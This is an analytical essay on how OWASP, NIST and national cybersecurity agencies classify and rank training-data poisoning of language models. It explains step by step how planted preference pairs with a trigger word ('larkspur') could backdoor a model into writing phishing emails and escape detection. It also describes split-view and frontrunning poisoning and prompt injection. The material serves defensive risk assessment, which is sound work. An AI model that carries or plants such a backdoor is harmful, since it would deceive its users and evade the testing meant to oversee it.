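# How security standards and government guidance rank training-data poisoning of language models

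## What training-data poisoning is and what a risk ranking measures

Training-data poisoning means planting or altering data that a model learns from to change how the model behaves. Security bodies agree that it is a danger to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but only some rank it against other risks. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes lists of risks that software developers use as checklists. Its 2026 list for applications built on language models ranks "data and model poisoning" fifth out of ten (OWASP, 2026). Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* gives the four risks above it, in order, as prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency (an AI system having more permissions than it needs) and supply chain.

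Other official bodies warn of poisoning without ranking it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes poisoning at length but does not recommend how much risk to tolerate, because that is "highly contextual". Joint guidelines from national cybersecurity agencies, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023), name data poisoning as a threat and tell providers what to do, but do not rank anything. Whether fifth place means that poisoning matters less than the four risks ranked higher depends on what the attack is and what a rank measures.

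### How a language model learns, and who can write to the data

Developers train a language model in roughly three steps. The first, pre-training, uses by far the most data. The model processes text, mostly from the web, and learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Each prediction error slightly changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted one with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It output George W. Bush's name, followed by fragments about internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

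Almost anyone who can publish on the web can add text to pre-training data. Some dataset publishers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may also be able to buy some of the listed domains and serve new content from them.

In the second step, supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example answers so that it learns to respond in the right form. This step uses much less data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model whose developers publish their data mix, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses its recipe of 2.1 million example answers followed by 150,000 preference pairs. About one in seven of the example answers comes from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between ordinary users and a chatbot, so strangers wrote at least the questions. Other fine-tuning data may come from employees, contractors,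 compilers of public datasets and whoever runs the AI models that generate synthetic answers.

The third step trains the model using preferences or rewards. In the standard version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces several answers to one prompt and people rank them. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, they adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for differing too much from a reference copy (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). An AI judge can replace the human rankers. For mathematics or code, a program can check the result and issue the reward directly. Developers of reasoning and agent models often skip preference tuning entirely, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026).

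Paid annotators, users whose ratings the developer collects, and anyone who controls the AI judge or the checking program can all write to this data. The agencies' guidelines accordingly count corrupted "user feedback" as data poisoning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes developers of live products repeatedly updating their preference data and reward models, and each update is another opportunity to poison the data.

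Alignment data consists of the example answers, preferences and reward signals that developers use to shape a model's conduct after pre-training. An attacker who corrupts the example answers can supply a behaviour directly. Reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes", according to *What Broke & Why*, so an attacker who corrupts only the reward can presumably amplify only what the model already does occasionally. Alignment data and pre-training data can also overlap. The Olmo 3 developers put 1.1 billion tokens from an older set of example answers into a late stage of base-model training, and any poison in that set would have entered at that stage.

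### One poisoned preference pair

Suppose an annotator is working for an attacker. The prompt asks for an email that pretends to come from the reader's bank. The last word of the prompt is "larkspur", which has nothing to do with the request. Answer A is the fraudulent email, and answer B declines to write it. An honest annotator would mark B as better, but this one marks A.

A common way to train a reward model gives each answer a score r and treats the chance that A beats B as

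P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A starts with a score of 0 and B with a score of 2, the formula gives A a 12% chance. Training on the poisoned pair increases that chance by raising r_A, lowering r_B, or both, while thousands of unpoisoned pairs without "larkspur" push the scores the other way. With enough poisoned pairs, the reward model can fit both sets by reversing its preference only when the word appears. The language model then learns to write responses that score highly. The intended result is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour learned in training that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Here, the finished model would refuse to write phishing emails unless the request includes "larkspur".

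Each poisoned pair looks like an annotator's mistake on its own. Testing the finished model may not help much either. OWASP's 2025 list entry *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* notes that a backdoor may leave the model's behaviour unchanged until the trigger appears, so a tester who does not know the trigger word sees an ordinary model. An attacker can also poison the data without a trigger to change the model's behaviour generally, but ordinary testing is then more likely to catch the change.

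### Attacks that resemble it

Several other attacks share the word "poisoning" or produce similar symptoms. They differ in what the attacker touches.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | Do the model's weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data poisoning | Text, example answers, preferences or rewards used in training | Yes, through training |
| Malicious model file | A published model or dataset package | Only if the attacker tampers with the weights; ordinary malware leaves them alone |
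| Retrieval poisoning | Documents in a store that a deployed model consults | No |
| Poisoned agent memory | Notes that an AI agent keeps from one task to the next | No |
| Prompt injection | Text given to the model in use | No |

Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. A web page that the model is summarising can contain an instruction to do something else, which the model may follow. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* defines the term more broadly, to include input from a legitimate user that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Retrieval poisoning and poisoned memory are often ways of delivering an injection, because the attacker plants the text where the model will later fetch it.

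Some common model file formats can run code when someone loads the model, so an attack through a malicious model file may involve no machine learning. The agencies therefore tell developers to treat imported models as untrusted third-party code.

The last column of the table matters most for repair. A company can delete a poisoned document from its store, but deleting poisoned training data doesn't change the weights of a model that has already learned from it. The categories can also overlap over time, because text that began as an injection becomes training data if a developer later trains on logs of live conversations.

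No entry on OWASP's list covers training-data poisoning alone. The fifth, data and model poisoning, also covers tampered weights, and its 2025 definition included embedding data, the numerical form in which retrieval systems store text. Other entries cover parts of the subject. SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications* describes the fourth, supply chain risk, as covering third-party training data that attackers could poison, and the ninth, vector and embedding weaknesses, as covering poisoned retrieval results and the technology behind AI memory. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* also places persistent memory under prompt injection.

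### What a rank adds to a warning

People who write official guidance can rank a risk against other risks, as OWASP does. They can classify it by type of attack, when it happens and what access it requires, as NIST does in its taxonomy. They can grade the evidence for it, as MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, does in ATLAS, its catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. Or they can prescribe controls, as the agencies do when they tell developers to publish cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints) of datasets and model files so that users can detect tampering.

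A security body may rank risks, grade the evidence for them, recommend defences, or do several of these. OWASP, for instance, both ranks risks and recommends defences. Only a ranking compares one risk with another. An agency that doesn't rank poisoning has not judged it a low risk, and a strong evidence grade shows that an attack works or has happened, but not how much harm it would do. The agencies come closest to rating severity when they advise in their guidelines that AI security risks be treated as critical wherever a compromise could cause widespread damage. That advice depends on the system and applies equally to every kind of attack.

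The usual yardstick for ordering risks is likelihood times impact. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* treats risk as typically a function of the two, and OWASP's general *Risk Rating Methodology* simply multiplies them. With invented figures:

| Risk | Times per year | Loss each time | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and severe | 0.01 (once a century) | $50 million | $500,000 |
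| Common and mild | 20 | $10,000 | $200,000 |

The rare risk ranks higher, though someone who kept a log for ten years would probably record about 200 mild events and have a 90% chance of recording no severe ones. The order also depends on the estimated rate of the severe event. If it happens once in 300 years, its expected loss falls to about $167,000 and the two risks switch places. Ten years without a severe event would not be enough to tell which rate is right, because that outcome is nearly as likely under the first rate (90%) as under the second (97%).

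Impact depends on whose loss the assessor counts. In a worked example from OWASP's methodology, a flaw scores 7.25 out of 9 for technical impact and 2.25 for business impact. With a medium likelihood, its severity is high on the first measure and low on the second. OWASP advises using the business figure when the assessor has good information about it. The 2026 list concerns risks to applications, and most companies that build applications use a model that someone else trained. Poisoned alignment data at a large model developer could reach thousands of these applications, but a ranking made from one application owner's point of view has no obvious way to count that wider impact.

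OWASP produced its 2026 ranking by comparing a vote of practitioners with records of incidents, not by multiplying likelihood by impact. The ranking does not measure the gaps between risks, so the fifth could be just behind the fourth or far below it.

### Three kinds of ground for a judgement

A claim that poisoning is likely or harmful can rest on incident evidence, demonstrations or threat modelling. Incident evidence consists of records of attacks or failures that happened outside research and authorised tests. In a demonstration, researchers or testers carry out the attack to show that it works. Threat modelling means working out what might go wrong from what an attacker could reach and do, and it does not require a past attack.

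For the "larkspur" pair, a threat modeller would ask who supplies the rankings, how many pairs one annotator can submit, whether anyone rechecks them, and who would gain from a model that writes phishing emails on request. To demonstrate the attack, a researcher would plant such pairs, train a model on them and count how often the trigger works. Incident evidence would come from a developer who discovered that an outsider had planted such pairs.

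Threat modelling is normal practice in security. Software designers have to plan for attacks before any have happened, much as engineers have to set a bridge's load limit before a lorry breaks it. OWASP's methodology places threat modelling early in a system's life, code review and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) later, and the discovery of a real compromise last. "Model the threats to your system" is one of the first instructions in the agencies' guidelines. Under NIST's guide, assessors estimate the likelihood of accidents and equipment failures from historical evidence and other data, but typically base the likelihood of deliberate attacks on the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets. One reason to treat attacks differently is that attackers adapt. The guide describes them switching targets or methods in response to defences, and tending to take the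 easiest path.

NIST's guide still takes past cases into account when grading a threat's relevance. The grades run from "confirmed", when the organisation itself has seen the attack, through "expected", when its peers or partners have, down to "possible", when a somewhat credible source has described it.

Each basis for a ranking can mislead. A threat model may include attacks that nobody will attempt, and it doesn't show how often attacks occur. Researchers who stage a demonstration choose the conditions, which may favor the attacker more than a real developer's pipeline would. Incident records include only what someone noticed and reported, and a working backdoor is hard to notice.

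## OWASP's ranking by practitioner vote and incident data

OWASP ranked poisoning third in its 2023 list for language-model applications, fourth in the 2025 edition and fifth in August 2026. These drops are weak evidence that concern about the attack is slowly declining, because OWASP also changed what the entry covers and, in 2026, how it orders the list.

### What the entry has covered

| Edition | Name of the entry | Rank | Scope | Basis of the order |
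|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Training Data Poisoning | 3 | Poisoned data | Vote |
| 2025 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | Adds tampered models and malware in model files | Vote |
| 2026 | Data and Model Poisoning | 5 | Adds retrieval augmentation and subversion of fine-tuning | Vote (about 75%) and incidents (about 25%) |

Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* describes the 2023 category as "focused solely on data poisoning". In the 2025 edition, released in November 2024, OWASP widened the category to include risks that don't require poisoned data, such as malware that runs when someone loads a model file. It defined data poisoning as manipulating pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding data to introduce "vulnerabilities, backdoors, or biases".

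The 2026 entry is broader. Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for AI systems, summarises it as covering any point where a system takes in, transforms, retrieves or reuses data. That includes retrieval augmentation, in which an application fetches documents for the model to consult. The entry also covers fine-tuning subversion, in which an attacker uses the tuning process to remove safety behaviour or install triggers. According to Respan, OWASP didn't give this attack its own entry because thin new categories would have fragmented the list for no gain.

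The three ranks therefore apply to three different categories. A tampered model on a file-sharing site could count towards fourth place in the 2025 edition but would hardly have counted towards third place in 2023. If anything, a broader category should attract more votes and incidents, so the wider scope doesn't explain the fall from third to fourth.

Poisoning's fall in the OWASP ranking can be explained by the movement of other entries. Between the first two editions, sensitive information disclosure rose from sixth to second and supply chain from fifth to third, both passing poisoning, while insecure output handling fell from second to fifth. Poisoning therefore dropped one place. In 2026 only excessive agency passed it, climbing from sixth to third as companies gave models tools and permissions. Voters could have been just as worried about poisoning as before. Advait Patel, a security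 engineer, made this point to ReversingLabs about output handling's fall to tenth in the 2026 list, calling it "a relative move on a crowded list".

The Supply Chain entry also complicates the comparison because it covers poisoned third-party data. It has ranked one place above the poisoning entry since 2025, so some of the concern about poisoning probably falls under that higher entry.

### How OWASP made the 2026 order

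For the first two editions, contributors nominated risks, debated them and voted. Steve Wilson, who founded the project and co-chairs it, told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the list began. That is a slight overstatement for poisoning, since OWASP's own entry cites Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted in 2016. But his description is otherwise fair, because contributors had little evidence beyond some demonstrations and their own reasoning about what attackers could do.

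For 2026, the project added incident data to its ranking. It gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, then built classifiers to sort them into categories. The classifiers could sort 6,639 of the records, or 86%, and the project left out the other 1,075 because they lacked enough detail. It then combined the incident data with the practitioners' vote, giving the vote three-quarters of the weight. Wilson said this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence the decision.

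The project's leaders told ReversingLabs that they favoured the vote because the list is a consensus product and because a single noisy year of incidents could override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They gave incident data a quarter of the weight because that is enough to move an entry by "a tier" when the vote and the incident data differ widely, but too little for imperfect data to reshape the list.

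The concern about noise is justified for rare events but much weaker for common ones. If a category averages 20 recorded incidents a year, chance alone will usually produce anything from 11 to 29, whereas a category that averages 1,000 will usually stay between about 940 and 1,060. If poisoning has few recorded incidents, as seems likely, its rank in the incident data could change from year to year by chance alone.

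Classifier errors would also distort the counts for rare categories most. If the classifiers wrongly filed one record in every 200 under poisoning, a hypothetical rate, they would add about 33 false cases. That would increase a count of 1,000 real cases by only about 3%, but if there were only 20 real cases, most of the total would be false. ReversingLabs, Respan and Invicti describe the method but give no error rate.

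The corpus also has no denominator. OWASP's better-known list for web applications draws on data covering more than 2.8 million applications, according to Respan, so an analyst can work out what share of them have a given flaw. The 6,639 incidents can show which problems people report most, but not how likely any one application is to have them.

Public vulnerability databases list flaws that someone has found in software, whether or not an attacker ever used them. Some of the 7,714 records are therefore probably weaknesses that a researcher reported before anyone exploited them, rather than attacks or failures. They are still useful evidence of where software breaks.

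### The scoring rule

A weight of three-quarters does not by itself define a ranking. It also matters what OWASP multiplied by it. The simplest method would be to average the ranks:

score = 0.75 × rank in the vote + 0.25 × rank on incidents,

with the lowest score coming first. The known facts about the top of the list are enough to test this. Practitioners put prompt injection first, and on incidents alone it would have dropped out of the top ten, so its incident rank was eleventh or worse. Sensitive information disclosure finished second, and Invicti describes it as the one entry where the vote and the incidents "fully agree", which presumably means second on both. Excessive agency finished third with close agreement between the two. If prompt injection was twelfth on incidents, and excessive agency was third on both measures, rank averaging gives:

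| Risk | Vote rank | Incident rank | Average | Order by average | Published order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 | 3.75 | 3 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 1 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 2 | 3 |

If OWASP had averaged the ranks, prompt injection would have fallen from first place to third. Moving it to eleventh on incidents would improve its score only to 3.5. To beat a score of 2.0, it would have to rank fourth or better on incidents, which contradicts what OWASP has said about it. So OWASP either did not average the ranks or made an exception after averaging them.

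A rule based on points instead of ranks could produce the published order. As an invented example, suppose OWASP gave each risk up to 100 points for its support in the vote and up to 100 for its share of incidents, then weighted the vote at 75% and incidents at 25%. If prompt injection scored 100 and 5, its total would be 76.25. If sensitive information disclosure scored 70 and 80, its total would be 72.5. Under this rule, a large enough lead in the vote keeps prompt injection first, because the lead only has to be more than a third of its deficit on incidents.

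There is one small hint that OWASP worked with something other than ranks. Invicti and Respan both say misinformation had the widest gap between the vote and the incident data: voters placed it near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident data. Prompt injection's gap was at least ten places, however, and a wider one is hard to fit between "near the bottom" and "near the top" of such a short list. The conflict would be resolved if OWASP measured the gaps in points, or if the descriptions were loosely worded.

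Alternatively, OWASP's leaders may have made an exception for prompt injection. Invicti attributes its first place mainly to what OWASP calls the defence effect, the argument that well-defended risks produce few public incidents. This suggests that the leaders discounted the low incident count. However, ReversingLabs reports them saying that the balance between vote and incidents determines every final ranking. If that is literally true, the formula alone put prompt injection first, and the defence effect only explains why its incident count was low. The difference matters for poisoning, which may also leave few public traces. If the leaders did adjust the result for prompt injection, a reader would want to know whether they considered doing the same for poisoning.

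Neither OWASP (2026), in its announcement of the list, nor the accounts by Invicti, ReversingLabs and Respan gives the exact rule.

### Where poisoning stood

The same sources do not give poisoning's rank in the vote, its rank on incidents, or the number of incidents that the classifiers assigned to it. These figures would settle most questions about its fifth-place ranking. The full document, which the security firm Citadelo (2026) says has grown from 46 pages to 122, may include them.

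That is a pity, because the final rank can hide very different situations. Under the points rule, all of these produce the same total:

| Points from the vote | Points from incidents | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 45 |
| 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 30 | 90 | 45 |

In the first row, nobody has recorded a poisoning, and the rank rests entirely on expert judgement. In the last row, poisoning happens all the time and practitioners underrate it. A security manager might sensibly respond to the first case by finding out whether anyone is looking for poisoned data, and to the last by starting to fix things immediately.

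Published commentary narrows this down only a little. Invicti identifies two places where the vote and the incident data differed sharply enough to move an entry, and the two gaps it discusses are for prompt injection and misinformation. Poisoning's two positions were therefore probably closer together. The security company Mend.io (2026) writes that practitioners are "calibrated to attacker-driven risk: injection, leakage, poisoning", while the record points to failures with no attacker. This suggests that voters ranked poisoning higher than its place in the incident data, but Mend.io gives no number for it and may only be naming attacks that security people tend to worry about. If the remark is taken at face value, I think poisoning falls between the first and second rows of the table.

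### What the classifiers could recognise as poisoning

A classifier can only sort an incident by what is in its record, and people who report incidents usually describe what went wrong without explaining the cause. For example, suppose a bank traced a wave of fraudulent emails to a chatbot with the "larkspur" backdoor, the trigger word that makes a model write phishing emails. The bank would report fraud, or a chatbot that ignored its rules. Poisoning would appear in the record only if someone found the trigger and traced it back to the annotator's rankings.

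OWASP's list makes this problem worse by ranking causes alongside effects. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a walk through the official document on a Taiwanese technology site, describes the document's three-ring diagram. The outer ring holds the ways into a system, the middle ring holds four weaknesses that make an attack worse, and the centre holds three final impacts. Poisoning presumably belongs in the outer ring with prompt injection and supply chain. Misinformation is an effect, and poisoned data is one possible cause. In one scenario in OWASP's 2025 entry, a competitor plants falsified documents in the training data and the model repeats the falsehoods. A user who noticed would report misinformation, and a classifier could reasonably file the report under that category.

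OWASP counted incidents but did not add up their costs, which weakens Mend.io's conclusion that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. Also, a record that names no attacker may describe either a model error or an attack that nobody traced.

Overlap between entries is another source of undercounting, because a classifier could file a poisoned dataset under supply chain, or a poisoned document store under vector and embedding weaknesses. It is unclear from the published accounts whether one record could count towards several categories. OWASP also published a separate list for agents in December 2025, and Respan reports that the risks of autonomous, tool-using systems now go there.

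There is also a bias in the other direction. Vulnerability databases suit flaws in identifiable products, such as a program that runs hidden code when it opens a model file. They have no obvious place for a few thousand corrupted preference pairs inside one developer's training set. If the entry collected a large number of incidents, many of them may well have been malicious model files. Even with the missing count, readers would therefore need to separate out those files to learn how often attackers poison training data.

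### Scenarios and references in the entry

The 2025 entry shows the kind of evidence OWASP has offered for the risk, and it is the version many readers see first. OWASP's pages for individual entries still carried the 2025 text when Eric checked on 5 August 2026, two days after the date on the new edition's download page.

OWASP gives five attack scenarios, all hypothetical, with no named victim, date or model. In the first, an attacker biases a model's output by manipulating training data or by prompt injection. In the second, toxic data gets through because it isn't filtered, which doesn't require an attacker. The third involves falsified documents. In the fourth, an attacker inserts misleading data through prompt injection. Only the fifth involves a backdoor, which OWASP says could lead to authentication bypass, data theft or hidden commands.

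The entry's list of common vulnerabilities is also mixed. One item concerns users who accidentally type confidential information into a system that later reveals it to others, which is a leak, and OWASP has a separate entry for leaks. Another is that unverified data makes errors more likely. The most specific item describes two attacks on web data. In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes what a web address serves after the dataset's publisher has listed it. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker edits a page, such as a Wikipedia article, shortly before someone takes a snapshot of it. OWASP wrongly describes both as exploiting "model training dynamics". They exploit the timing of data collection, and would work the same way whatever model someone later trained on the data.

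The eleven references are stronger than the scenarios. Judging by what each covers, they divide roughly as follows:

| Kind of evidence | References | What they concern |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 2 | Tay; malicious models that the security company JFrog found on the model-sharing site Hugging Face |
| Demonstrations | 5 | Poisoned instruction data; poisoned web datasets; backdoors that survive safety training; tampered weights (PoisonGPT); code hidden in model files |
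| Explanation and commentary | 4 | General articles on poisoning, backdoors and model repositories |

The division is slightly imprecise, since some commentary also includes worked examples. But of the two incidents, only Tay involves a system that learned from what attackers fed it, and it predates today's language models by years. The "silent backdoor" in the JFrog case is code that runs on the computer of whoever loads the model, not a behaviour learned in training.

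The entry's evidence for poisoned training data in modern language models consists of demonstrations. They are a reasonable basis for a warning, but they give voters very little help in deciding whether poisoning should rank third, fifth or eighth, because they don't measure how often anyone attempts the attack.

### Preference data and the advice to developers

OWASP's 2025 entry does not mention preference data, reward models, human feedback or the annotators who rank answers. It names three stages, pre-training, fine-tuning and embedding, and describes fine-tuning as "adapting models to specific tasks". A generous reader could take that to include the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but a developer using the entry as a checklist might not.

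The 2026 revision comes closer. Respan says one purpose of fine-tuning subversion is to remove a model's safety behaviour, which is an attack on the results of alignment training. Eric also lists continual learning among the stages the entry covers, which would include continued training on users' ratings. Still, neither summary mentions preferences or rewards, and both seem to describe an attacker who can run or redirect the tuning. An annotator who submits a few dishonest rankings has far less access and is harder to spot.

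Some of the advice in the 2025 entry would still help against that annotator. OWASP tells developers to track where data came from, vet data vendors rigorously and keep versions of datasets so that they can detect changes. If a developer caught one dishonest annotator, a record of who ranked which pair would let them remove everything else that person had submitted, although the model would still need retraining. Monitoring training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training examples, looks less promising because a small set of poisoned pairs may barely change it. OWASP also suggests testing a model's robustness with "adversarial techniques, such as federated learning". This is plainly confused, because federated learning is a way of training one model across many separate holders of data, not a way of testing it, and it gives each holder a chance to submit poisoned data.

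Companies that build on someone else's model can't use the advice on training. For them, the 2026 edition's central message is to assume that attackers will fool the model and to limit what it can then reach. Eric reviewed the recommended defences for all ten entries and found that six consist essentially of minimal permissions, authorisation outside the model and checks on where its output goes. Poisoning only partly fits this pattern, because its entry includes sandboxing and anomaly detection but relies mainly on control over data throughout the model's life.

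Limiting permissions would still reduce the damage from some backdoors. For example, no trigger could make a poisoned model send payments if it had no permission to send them. Limiting permissions would not help against "larkspur", because there the attacker wants only text, which the application is meant to produce.

### The case for asking practitioners

The 2026 results are a good argument against giving incidents more weight in OWASP's ranking. On the raw incident count, prompt injection would have dropped off the list, although language models still have no reliable way to separate instructions from data and companies now connect them to email, files and payment systems. Few people who secure these systems would accept a checklist that left it out. This reasoning is slightly circular, since it uses expert opinion to justify correcting the data with expert opinion, but the technical weakness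 exists however experts vote.

Practitioners also know things that never reach an incident database. A tester who broke into a client's system usually can't publish the result, and a company that caught an attack early has little reason to announce it. A vote lets practitioners use what they know without revealing it. Voters can also consider changes that past incidents can't reflect, such as the spread of agents, and harm that would be severe but has not happened yet. This matters a good deal for poisoning because a working backdoor is hard to notice.

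The first list offers some support for the method. According to ReversingLabs, Wilson recalls that in 2023 the community thought prompt injection was like SQL injection, an old attack on databases that careful programmers can largely prevent. They were wrong about how easy prompt injection would be to fix, but they still directed developers to the right problem by ranking it first, where it has stayed in all three editions.

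Misinformation is the main counterexample. Voters ranked it near the bottom while incident data placed it near the top, which suggests that security practitioners pay most attention to the dangers they have trained for. Patel describes the vote as a measure of what practitioners are worried about and focused on. Headlines and the previous edition of the list can influence those worries. A voter who has worked for over a year from a list that ranks poisoning fourth is unlikely to rank it ninth without a strong reason, so agreement between editions partly reflects the influence of the earlier ranking.

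How much this supports poisoning's fifth place depends on who voted. A large group of voters can outperform any one of them if their errors are independent and they have some relevant experience. Most have some experience of prompt injection, because anyone with access to a chatbot can try it, but Respan points out that testing for poisoning requires access to the build pipeline, the model registry and the route by which data comes in. Poisoning the preference data of a major model would happen inside one of a small number of companies, where few of the voters have ever worked. OWASP's announcement credits hundreds of experts and a community of over 30,000 that includes researchers and AI developers, but it does not break down the vote. If the people who train models put poisoning second and everyone else put it sixth, the average would not show that the better-informed voters ranked it higher.

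## NIST's classification of poisoning attacks

NIST does not rank attacks, so it avoids the problem of whose votes to count. Its main publication on poisoning, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, gives security staff and AI researchers a common set of names for attacks and defences. Vassilev and colleagues released the current edition, AI 100-2 E2025, in March 2025. They come from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and the American and British government institutes for AI safety and security, and they drew on published research, conversations with experts and their own work. NIST describes the publication as voluntary guidance, and it creates no legal duties.

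NIST's scheme classifies an attack by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. It doesn't require an estimate of likelihood or impact. In the 2023 edition, Vassilev and colleagues said that quantifying likelihoods was beyond their scope.

### Poisoning a predictive model

Most of NIST's detail on poisoning concerns predictive AI, meaning systems that sort or score things, such as spam filters and malware detectors. Vassilev and colleagues reuse the same classes of attack for language models.

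Two especially relevant attacker goals are to disrupt availability, making the system useless or unreliable for everyone, and to violate integrity, making it give the answers the attacker wants. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a gray-box attacker is somewhere in between.

| Class | Attacker's goal | Access | Knowledge |
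|---|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Make the model worse on all inputs | Some training examples, sometimes with their labels | Minimal for simply flipping labels; often full for optimised attacks |
| Targeted poisoning | Change the answer on a few chosen inputs | Usually training examples but not their labels | Varies; minimal for some attacks on a whole subgroup |
| Backdoor poisoning | Change the answer when a trigger appears | Training examples and later inputs, or the training code | No single level given |
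| Model poisoning | Any of the above | The model itself, or updates to it | No single level given |

In one early availability attack, researchers trained a spam filter on spam containing added words from legitimate email. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate email. A developer can usually notice this kind of attack because the model's overall accuracy falls.

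Targeted poisoning is harder to notice because it changes only a few answers. Most studies of it assume that the attacker can't choose the labels, because otherwise inserting a few mislabelled examples would be enough. This assumption is realistic for malware detectors, where anyone can submit a file but antivirus tools label it.

The first backdoor attacks targeted image classifiers. In 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training pictures and changed their labels, and the classifier then put any picture with the patch into the attacker's chosen category. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over data both in training and in use, since someone has to supply the trigger after training.

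Model poisoning attacks alter the model directly rather than through its training data. In federated learning, for example, a compromised device can send harmful updates to the shared model. The class also includes model files with maliciously altered weights.

The knowledge column is the weakest part of the scheme. NIST defines the levels of attacker knowledge carefully but does not assign one to each class of attack. This makes likelihood harder to estimate, because far more people could carry out an attack that needs no inside knowledge than one that requires the developer's private data. NIST does explain that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test systems against the worst case.

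### Where poisoning sits among attacks on language models

For generative AI, which includes language models, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse to the list of attacker goals. In misuse, the attacker wants to get around restrictions the owner has placed on the model, such as its refusal to write phishing emails.

NIST groups attacks mainly by where the attacker gets in. It classifies data poisoning and model poisoning as supply-chain attacks, since in both cases the attacker corrupts something that a developer takes in from outside. It covers prompt injection in two sections, one on attackers who use the model themselves and one on attackers who plant text where the model will read it.

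NIST defines poisoning more narrowly than OWASP does. NIST treats retrieval poisoning as a form of indirect prompt injection, whereas OWASP's 2026 entry on poisoning includes retrieval. NIST's scheme entirely excludes ordinary malware in a model file, because the 2025 edition covers only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning.

### A poisoned preference dataset

To see what the scheme can do, suppose a developer buys 50,000 preference pairs from a data vendor, and one of the vendor's annotators works for an attacker. The annotator has submitted 250 pairs in which the prompt contains the trigger word "larkspur" and the preferred answer is a phishing email. In NIST's terms:

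| Dimension | Classification |
|---|---|
| System | Generative |
| Stage | Training, after pre-training |
| Goal | Misuse, because the attacker wants to bypass refusals |
| Access | Some of the training data, including its labels; later, the ability to send a prompt |
| Knowledge | Black-box, because the annotator needs to know nothing about the model's design |
| Class | Backdoor poisoning |

Small changes to the attack would change its class. If the annotator dropped the trigger and marked answers at random to make the model generally worse, the attack would be availability poisoning. If the pairs rewarded false answers about one company, it would be targeted poisoning. If the vendor trained a reward model on the bad pairs and sold the model instead of the pairs, the buyer would face model poisoning.

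The example also shows a gap in the index at the front of the report, which gives each attack a code. Vassilev and colleagues describe a backdoor phrase that works as a universal jailbreak, making the model comply with any request it would normally refuse. "Larkspur" would have been such a phrase if the annotator had applied it to all kinds of harmful requests. But the index lists backdoor poisoning under integrity and privacy, and only prompt injection under misuse. A company that used the index to look up ways to bypass its model's refusals would miss the poisoned preferences.

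More importantly for ranking, the classification would be the same if the annotator had submitted 25,000 pairs instead of 250. It also doesn't depend on how many pairs the vendor rechecks or how many people use the finished model, so two developers with very different risks would get identical entries.

### What changed between 2023 and 2025

NIST published the 2023 edition in January 2024, when chatbots built on large language models had been in wide use for about a year. The 2025 edition covers the training of these models in much more detail.

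| Subject | 2023 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | One sentence on its possible vulnerability to poisoning | Names instruction tuning as a target |
| Human feedback | Presented as a defence against prompt injection | Also named as a target |
| Malware in model files | Has its own section | Left to ordinary cybersecurity |
| Real poisoning incidents | No section | A short section with three cases |

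The change most relevant to alignment data concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback. Vassilev and colleagues had suggested this method as a way to make models behave better under attack. In 2025, they added that poisoning may affect this stage and instruction tuning (training on example answers), because developers may deliberately collect the data from many people. They also included a diagram of the training pipeline for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, that shows the human comparisons and the reward model as separate steps.

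NIST names preference data as a target of poisoning, which OWASP's 2025 entry does not. But NIST covers it in only part of one sentence, and none of the defences it lists for language models is specific to annotators. NIST tells developers that hired annotators could poison the feedback, but not how many annotators should check each pair of responses.

### The evidence behind the classification

The 2025 edition's passages on poisoning predictive models cite more than forty studies in which researchers designed or tested attacks. The passages also cite a survey of the research, a set of interviews with companies, and sources for three real incidents, including Tay. All three incidents involved systems that kept learning from new data after release.

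NIST's passages on data and model poisoning of language models cite only eight sources. Seven are research studies of attacks, and the eighth is about how much data a large model needs. None reports an incident or surveys practitioners. Like the demonstrations that OWASP cites, the attack studies don't measure how often anyone tries these attacks.

NIST also gives different impressions of how practical poisoning is. In the part on predictive AI, it calls these attacks "difficult to mount in the real world" because they require control over the training process. In the part on language models, it says they "may be practical", since an attacker may need only a small portion of the data.

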